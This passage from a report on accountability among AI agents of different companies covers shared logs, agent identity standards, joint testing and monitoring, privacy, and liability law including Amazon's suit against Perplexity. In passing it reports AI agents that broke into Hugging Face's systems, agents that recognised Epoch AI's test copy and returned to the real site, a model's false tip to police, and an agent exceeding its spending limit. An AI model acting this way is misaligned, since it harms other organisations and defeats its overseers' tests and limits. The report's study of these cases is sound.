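Now suppose the haulier delivers by express and charges $900. The firm's log contains a limit of $500, the supplier's contains a request for "delivery by Thursday at the latest", and the haulier's contains an order for express service. The three companies could make these records easier to compare by preparing in advance:

1. The firm gives the delivery an identifier, and every later message includes it.
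2. Each company records what its agent received, decided and sent, and which earlier event led to it.
3. Each company signs its part of the log and promptly sends the others a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log.
4. After a dispute, an investigator links the parts through the identifiers, so the companies' clocks don't have to agree exactly.

Otsuka and colleagues found no standard for making three companies' logs consistent, or even for putting them in compatible formats. Without one, the investigator would have to ask both the haulier and the supplier whether the haulier's "service level 2" and the supplier's "by Thursday" refer to the same request.

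Li and Xia propose a more complete design, the trust-evidence envelope. It starts with a fixed description of the task, the companies involved and what they will rely on the records for. Each company then adds signed statements about authority, decisions, actions and cancellations. Nobody can overwrite another company's statement. A correction becomes a new entry that identifies the one it corrects, so disagreements stay visible.

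Not every record needs this treatment. Li and Xia reserve it for claims that meet three conditions:

- The claim depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
- Someone has to rely on the claim without letting the organisation that made it control all the evidence.
- People must still be able to check or challenge the claim after a cancellation, failure or dispute.

The firm's own log is enough for the purchasing agent's permission to read the firm's inventory, because that permission meets none of the three conditions. The haulier's claim that the buyer approved a $900 charge meets all of them.

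Signed statements can still be false. An attacker who controls the haulier's system can sign an express order that nobody placed. Li and Xia call this evidence laundering, because a valid signature makes false evidence look credible. Exchanging fingerprints helps to expose later edits and companies that show different histories to different partners, but it can't reveal an event that a company never recorded.

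The system that receives an agent's request can provide some protection, because it keeps a log that the agent didn't write. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and check it against that log. The author co-founded the security company Mitiga, but the advice doesn't depend on its products. The advice is less useful in this dispute because the receiving system belongs to the haulier, which wants its $900. The supplier's record of its own request would be better evidence against the haulier, although the supplier may also want to avoid blame.

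Companies also have to keep the logs long enough for incidents to come to light. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no records from either incident left to compare.

If the records still conflict, someone has to decide which to believe. Li and Xia say the companies should name that person or institution before work begins. A marketplace can do this in its rules. In the delivery example, the firm and the haulier may each have a contract with the supplier but none with each other, so they may not share a procedure for settling disputes even if every log is perfect. Li and Xia leave legal responsibility outside their design. They built no prototype, so nobody yet knows how much the extra records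 would cost or how often they would settle a dispute.

### Extending current standards or starting again

NIST, the US standards agency, wants to build on identity systems that companies already use. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began by asking open questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. It received more than 600 responses.

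In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that many early deployments repeat old mistakes, such as sharing passwords, using keys that never expire and granting too much access. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to the user or system that operates it, and short-lived tokens that work only for a particular service. It also recommends that agents sign requests with a secret key to prove that a token is theirs, so that a thief can't use a stolen token without the key. Like Reid and colleagues, NIST warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

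Companies can follow most of this advice for their own agents today. NIST accepts that this is harder with consumers' agents, because a shop has little control over them and may mistake an agent for the customer. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for temporary access, records that agents can't alter, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. To stop a confused deputy, a company has to combine several of these principles, including the use of fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide access.

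NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that one demonstration involves agents in software development. That demonstration will probably reveal more about a single operator than about a chain of three companies.

Otsuka and colleagues doubt that extending systems designed for people to agents will be enough. They rated ten standards and guidance documents and found only one ready for production. It identifies running software but doesn't cover what the software is allowed to do. Several of the others, such as a list of security risks, were never meant to be complete systems. Still, Otsuka and colleagues argue that engineering alone can't close the gaps, because agents are easy to copy, often lack lasting memory and can respond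 differently to the same input.

That argument is stronger for some gaps than for others. Proof of authority after several handoffs seems to be missing mainly because nobody has agreed on a format and vocabulary, the kind of problem standards bodies exist to solve. No signature can prove that an agent is still pursuing its principal's purpose. But companies face a similar problem with employees, who can hold a valid pass and still act against their employer, and they manage it with spending limits, audits and contracts. They can do the same with agents while they improve the agents' credentials.

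### What partial adoption achieves

All of these designs are less useful if few agents take part. Suppose a share *p* of agents have an identity that others can check, and agents meet at random. Both agents will then be checkable in a share *p*² of meetings, and all three will be checkable in a share *p*³ of three-agent chains like the delivery.

| Agents with checkable identity | Meetings where both have it | Meetings where at least one has it | Chains where all three have it |
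|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 51% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 13% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% | 34% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 73% |

Adoption has to reach about 71% before both sides can identify each other in half of all meetings. Early growth in adoption also adds less to the share of such meetings than later growth does. Going from 30% to 40% adds seven percentage points, while going from 70% to 80% adds 15.

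Agents also have to check each other's identities. If 30% of agents have an identity, and each of those checks its counterparty's half the time, independently of the other, both sides check in about 2% of meetings.

Real agents don't meet at random, which could make partial adoption more useful. Suppose the 30% of agents with identity all trade in one marketplace, have as many meetings as other agents, and spend 90% of those meetings with each other. Both sides then have identity in 27% of all meetings, three times the 9% expected if agents met at random. A marketplace or an industry that adopts a standard together can therefore benefit long before most of the internet does. Identity may help less on the open internet than the table suggests, because dishonest operators have the most reason to stay unidentified.

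### Testing and monitoring together

Companies can also share control before anything goes wrong by running a joint test environment. Each company could connect its real agent to a copy of the marketplace with fake money and orders. The other companies would see only the agent's messages, so its owner wouldn't have to reveal the agent's model or instructions. That might ease the commercial worries that make developers reluctant to take part.

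The number of combinations is a larger obstacle. Twenty companies make 190 pairs and 6,840 possible three-company chains, counting each order of handoffs separately. When one company updates its agent, 19 pairs and 1,026 chains change. A marketplace could require each new version to pass a standard set of tests and then try it with a random selection of other companies' agents, but this would still miss some bad combinations.

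Li and Xia outline a protocol for such tests. Before the test begins, the organisers decide the tasks, the attacks and how they will judge the results. The attacks include replayed requests, missing records and companies that give different partners different histories. In the delivery, a test might cancel the buyer's authority while the supplier's agent is still talking to the haulier's, then check whether the truck still leaves. Li and Xia have not yet run the protocol. Even good results would have limits, because agents may recognise a test environment. Some of the agents that attacked Epoch AI recognised a copy of its website and returned to the real one.

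Population-level monitoring would continue this work after deployment. Suppose an attacker sends four suspicious requests to each of 50 companies, and each company investigates only after receiving ten. No company investigates, although together they have received 200. A shared monitor could detect the pattern if it can link the requests, as Perplexity did within its own systems.

The monitor would also collect warnings about harmless agents. A popular shopping agent that asks 50 companies four unusual questions each could look just like the attacker, so the monitor should compare agents with others that do similar work rather than simply add up warnings. Companies could share fingerprints of suspicious messages to keep the contents private, but an attacker can defeat an exact match by changing one word. A shared model trained without pooling the messages, as banks did in Swift's fraud trial,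 might recognise reworded attacks if companies had enough confirmed examples.

Someone also needs permission to act on a warning. A marketplace could suspend one agent or pause all trading, as a stock exchange's circuit breaker does. On the open internet, a shared monitor could only warn its members. Chan and colleagues include incident reporting in their infrastructure. The reports would help identify what such a monitor should look for, but companies would have to report problems that embarrass them.

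### Privacy, anonymity and gatekeeping

A checkable identity for an agent makes it easier to track the person using it. If a shopper's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a recruitment site, the three could combine their records about the shopper. To make this harder, the agent could use a different identifier for each site. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows that the agent holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

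Otsuka and colleagues object that credential checks leave a trail, because someone can record when each check happened and who made it. An issuer could reduce the problem by publishing one long list of cancelled credentials. Websites would download the whole list, so the issuer couldn't tell which credential they were checking. But investigators need to link an agent's actions across companies, which these methods prevent, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no system that fully achieves both privacy and traceability. As a compromise, Li and Xia would give each auditor only the records needed for a stated purpose and mark what has been left out, leaving the auditor to decide whether the gaps matter.

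Some people have good reasons to remain anonymous. A journalist might use an agent to test whether a landlord quotes different rents to different applicants, and would learn little if the agent had to disclose who was using it. The best solution is to require identification only when someone may have to be held responsible for the result. An agent could read a public price list anonymously but would have to identify its principal before charging a freight account. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research on such tiered checks.

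For cases in between, an issuer could know the principal's name but reveal it only under a court order. This protects the journalist from the landlord, but not from a hostile government or a thief who breaks into the issuer's records.

Identity rules can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Hobbyists and small firms often lack the staff that large companies have to manage credentials. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict rules may therefore select for resources more than for honesty. They add that employees whose agents get blocked may move those agents to unmonitored channels. They don't measure how often this happens, but many companies already know less about their agents than they think. In the Gravitee survey, organisations reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, yet on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

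Free, automatic certificates like those Let's Encrypt issues to websites would remove much of the cost of establishing basic identity, but a person still has to spend time checking that a haulier is licensed and insured. Small firms would be at a disadvantage if every counterparty demanded the more expensive check. A marketplace that sells its own services might also write the rules to exclude rivals' agents. This would be harder if several independent issuers could approve agents under published criteria and rejected operators could appeal.

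Counterparties can also accept other kinds of assurance. A haulier doesn't need to know who sent an agent if the agent pays in advance and the goods are harmless.

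## Laws, contracts and official guidance

Better identification and records can help the engineering firm identify whose agent caused a loss, but law and contracts determine who pays for it. The agent can't pay, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* argues that existing law on contracts, negligence, defective products and agency can assign responsibility, although agents' speed and scale strain it. The argument is most convincing when one organisation runs every agent.

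### One organisation's agents

If a firm's purchasing agent and freight agent together send a truck to the wrong address, the haulier can bill the firm without working out which agent made the mistake. The firm needs to know which one it was only if it wants to prevent a repeat or claim compensation from a vendor.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also states that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it.

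IMDA wants operators to limit risks before deployment, make specific people accountable, add technical controls and train users. It also wants operators to track how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, to catch reviewers who approve proposals without thinking.

One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests into three groups by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A purchase from another company would be a poor fit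 for the first group, because the buyer often can't reverse it alone.

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gave stricter advice, which is also not binding. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that each organisation define who is legally accountable for its agents, that people rather than agents decide which actions need approval, and that agents be unable to edit their own logs. A firm that followed this advice strictly would probably let its agent prepare a $20,000 server order but not place it.

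Both documents treat outside agents mainly as products or components that a company brings into its own systems. IMDA recommends contracts that cover security, performance and data protection, and advises companies to ask vendors for details of their agents' abilities and logs of the agents' tool use. If a vendor can't provide enough information, IMDA advises the company to restrict the agent's access or consider building its own. A supplier bargaining against the company has much less reason to reveal how its agent works than a vendor that wants the company's business.

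The five countries' agencies also advise organisations to refuse any agent that isn't in a trusted registry. A marketplace could apply that rule to its members' agents. A retailer that applied it to a public order form would turn away customers' declared agents, while undeclared ones could still pass as people.

### A purchase above the lowered limit

The earlier example of the missed spending limit shows how the law treats a deal between two companies' agents. Suppose the buyer lowered its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent then agreed to pay $15,000. The buyer now wants to cancel the deal.

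In the US, the firm can't escape the deal just because two programs made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted. Under section 14, as enacted by the Maine Legislature, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. But other law determines the contract's terms, and section 14 doesn't settle whether the purchasing agent had authority to spend $15,000.

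One way to answer that is to apply the law on human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told it to do and what it reasonably understands the task to require. The firm would argue that this authority fell to $10,000 when the buyer changed the limit. The supplier could reply that the purchasing agent had not yet received the new limit.

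The supplier might win even if the firm is right about that. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal who has presented an AI agent as authorised remains bound to a counterparty who deals in good faith and doesn't know that the authority has ended. The supplier couldn't see the firm's access system, and $15,000 was a plausible price for the servers. The supplier would find it much harder to claim good faith if the agent had agreed to pay $2 million.

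A court might instead treat the purchasing agent as a tool, like an automatic ordering program. The firm would probably still have to pay, because its own software accepted the price and the supplier had no part in the failure to apply the new limit.

UETA also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses this rule in connection with agents that exceed their instructions. The rule probably wouldn't help here, because the mistake came from the firm's own software.

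A human agent who exceeds their authority can be liable for the result, but the firm can't recover $5,000 from an AI agent. The firm might recover the money from the vendor if its contract with the vendor required the AI agent to check its limit before every commitment, so the firm should ask for that clause when it buys the agent.

Another solution is to tell counterparties what an agent may do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority to make a purchase. However, if those limits include a spending cap, sellers would learn the most the buyer can pay, unless a marketplace kept the cap private and blocked any order above it.

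### What a marketplace's terms can settle

A marketplace can decide many of these questions in the terms participants accept when they join. UETA lets parties change the effect of many of its provisions by agreement, so the terms could make an order final only after a cooling-off period.

The terms can also assign losses that occur before a change in authority reaches everyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system that sends each withdrawal of authority to every counterparty's system, blocks later deals and records when each system received the notice. A contract then determines who bears losses before receipt. If the buyer lowers the limit at 10:00 and the supplier's system receives the change at 10:02, the buyer might have to honour an order over the new limit placed at 10:01, but not one placed at 10:03.

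The full system is still a proposal, but a marketplace that handles every order could adopt a simple version on its own. The firm would then have a strong reason to report changes quickly, and the supplier would know when it could no longer rely on the old limit.

Payments add another set of contracts. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that platforms following the payment networks' rules will probably avoid network fines. Customers could still claim that a platform broke its contract with them or exceeded the authority they had delegated. The marketplace, payment platform and agent vendor may therefore each have terms that seem reasonable alone but assign the same loss differently.

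Consumer purchases are harder to settle by contract. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* notes that retailers generally have to make sure customers understand terms such as cancellation rights, and that it is unclear whether showing those terms to an agent is enough. It can also be hard to prove how much authority a customer gave an agent, and the retailer may bear the cost during a dispute.

Reid and colleagues point out that dispute procedures also work at human speed. If a fault makes an agent overpay by $8 on each of 1,000 orders, the firm loses $8,000, but no single order is worth disputing. A marketplace could let participants combine claims with the same cause, but its terms would bind only the companies and people who had accepted them.

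### Amazon and Perplexity

On the open internet, companies can disagree about whether an agent was allowed to visit a site. Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop for the user. Amazon has terms of use, but the companies dispute whether it can exclude an assistant that a customer has chosen to use.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity later resumed it, disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

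Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It complained that Perplexity's assistant, Comet, entered customers' password-protected accounts in violation of Amazon's terms of service (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon also said that Comet made shopping on its site worse and created privacy risks (EMARKETER, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). On appeal, it called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

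Perplexity argues that the assistant is like a human one. If so, the customer's permission should be enough, since the customer has a right to use the account.

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies while a case continues. The court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

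On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges concluded that it was probably the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. If Perplexity wasn't accessing them, it didn't need Amazon's authorisation under the CFAA.

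The court based this on how Comet works. According to the judges, quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the store. It also needs direction from the user. The result might therefore differ for an agent that ran entirely on a company's servers and shopped for weeks without further direction.

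Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the court also considered a ban an unnecessary burden on Perplexity and a restriction on new technology. Civil-liberties groups had supported a narrower reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Amazon said it disagreed with the decision but remained confident in its case.

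The decision lifted the ban and sent the case back to the lower court, so it isn't a final judgment. The judges also limited their ruling to the facts before them. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call the decision an early and influential guide to retailers' legal options. A retailer can't count on the anti-hacking law to exclude an agent that a customer directs from their own browser, but it may have other options, such as enforcing its terms of use or blocking agents it can recognise.

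The ruling also doesn't decide who pays if Comet orders the wrong product. Total Retail warns retailers not to assume that they can hold customers to every purchase an agent makes. The ruling would probably be little help to an operator whose agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because no customer had directed those agents to use an account.

As a more general solution, *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes giving account holders the right to let certified agents use their accounts. Account holders would have to give explicit permission for each task and could withdraw it without closing the account. Irreversible payments and changes to security settings would need separate confirmation. The proposal would protect account holders' choice of agent, but websites would have to trust whoever certified the agents.

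Australian guidance for operators whose agents deal with strangers focuses on prevention. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* repeats the advice to treat anonymous counterparties as untrusted. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review agents' actions, particularly when they deal with outside services or other users. These recommendations are voluntary and don't determine who pays when precautions fail.

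### Duties for the companies that build models

The engineering firm and its supplier may both use models that another company trained. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its duties take effect in stages. It distinguishes providers, which develop models or systems, from deployers, which use them. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and inform companies that build on them about the models' abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

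The Act's main duties for deployers apply when they use systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs. An agent that buys servers would probably not be classified as high-risk. The Act also has no rule for dividing the cost between two deployers whose agents jointly order the wrong servers.

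The US approach to agents relies more on voluntary standards. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports standards for secure agents that can work together, and the agency also works on identity.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a rule could help a victim who can identify the model's developer but not the agent's operator. But if developers paid for all the damage, operators could become less careful in choosing an agent's tools, permissions and spending limits.

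### Harms with no single cause

Existing law works best when it can assign a loss without finding its cause. Suppose the servers arrive with too little memory because three agents each made a reasonable assumption. The contract could make the seller pay for any mistake that results from a detail its agent filled in. The firm would then only have to show that the seller's agent filled in the memory figure, not that anyone was careless. Without such a clause, the firm might have no claim, since the supplier could have delivered exactly what the order said.

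The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an investigation method called CAST, which looks for causes in the design of the whole system. This could reveal how to prevent another wrong order, but it doesn't determine who should pay for one that has already been placed.

Price rises without an agreement are a stronger challenge to the claim that existing law is enough. In the earlier example, five sellers' agents learned to match each other's prices and customers overpaid. US law against price fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors, and matching a rival's public price isn't an agreement by itself. Customers may therefore have no claim against any of the five companies, even if they know which companies profited.

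The philosopher Christian List uses the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person. In an interview published by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, he points out that companies create similar gaps, which the law can fill by making the company itself liable even if no employee or manager is individually at fault. List sees this as a possible template for AI, though not all of it will carry over.

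List argues that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has to represent its environment in some way, have goals and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public space doesn't, even if it forms patterns that no individual intended.

The engineering firm's team of agents might meet List's conditions, but the law hardly needs to treat the team as a separate agent, because a victim can already sue the firm. The five pricing agents seem more like the crowd, because each pursues profit for its own seller and the group has no obvious goal of its own. List's idea is therefore least useful for the pricing agents, even though their customers have the greatest need for a new remedy.

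It could be more useful when several companies set up a team of agents for a joint project. The team might share a goal and a record of its work, but it would have no money to compensate anyone. The law can punish a corporation by taking its assets, and List raises the related question of how to punish an AI system. The companies could pay into a compensation fund before the project starts, or create a company to own the system and take responsibility for it.

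Argentina's government has considered recognising AI-run corporations as legal entities, according to Franklin and Rachman. Victims could then sue the corporation, but the people behind it could leave it with almost no money. A law allowing these corporations would therefore need to require insurance or minimum funds.

Regulating each seller's conduct may be more practical for the pricing agents than holding the group liable. A regulator could, for example, limit how quickly pricing software may respond to a competitor's price change. It could then check each seller's compliance separately, without proving that the five agents had agreed on anything.
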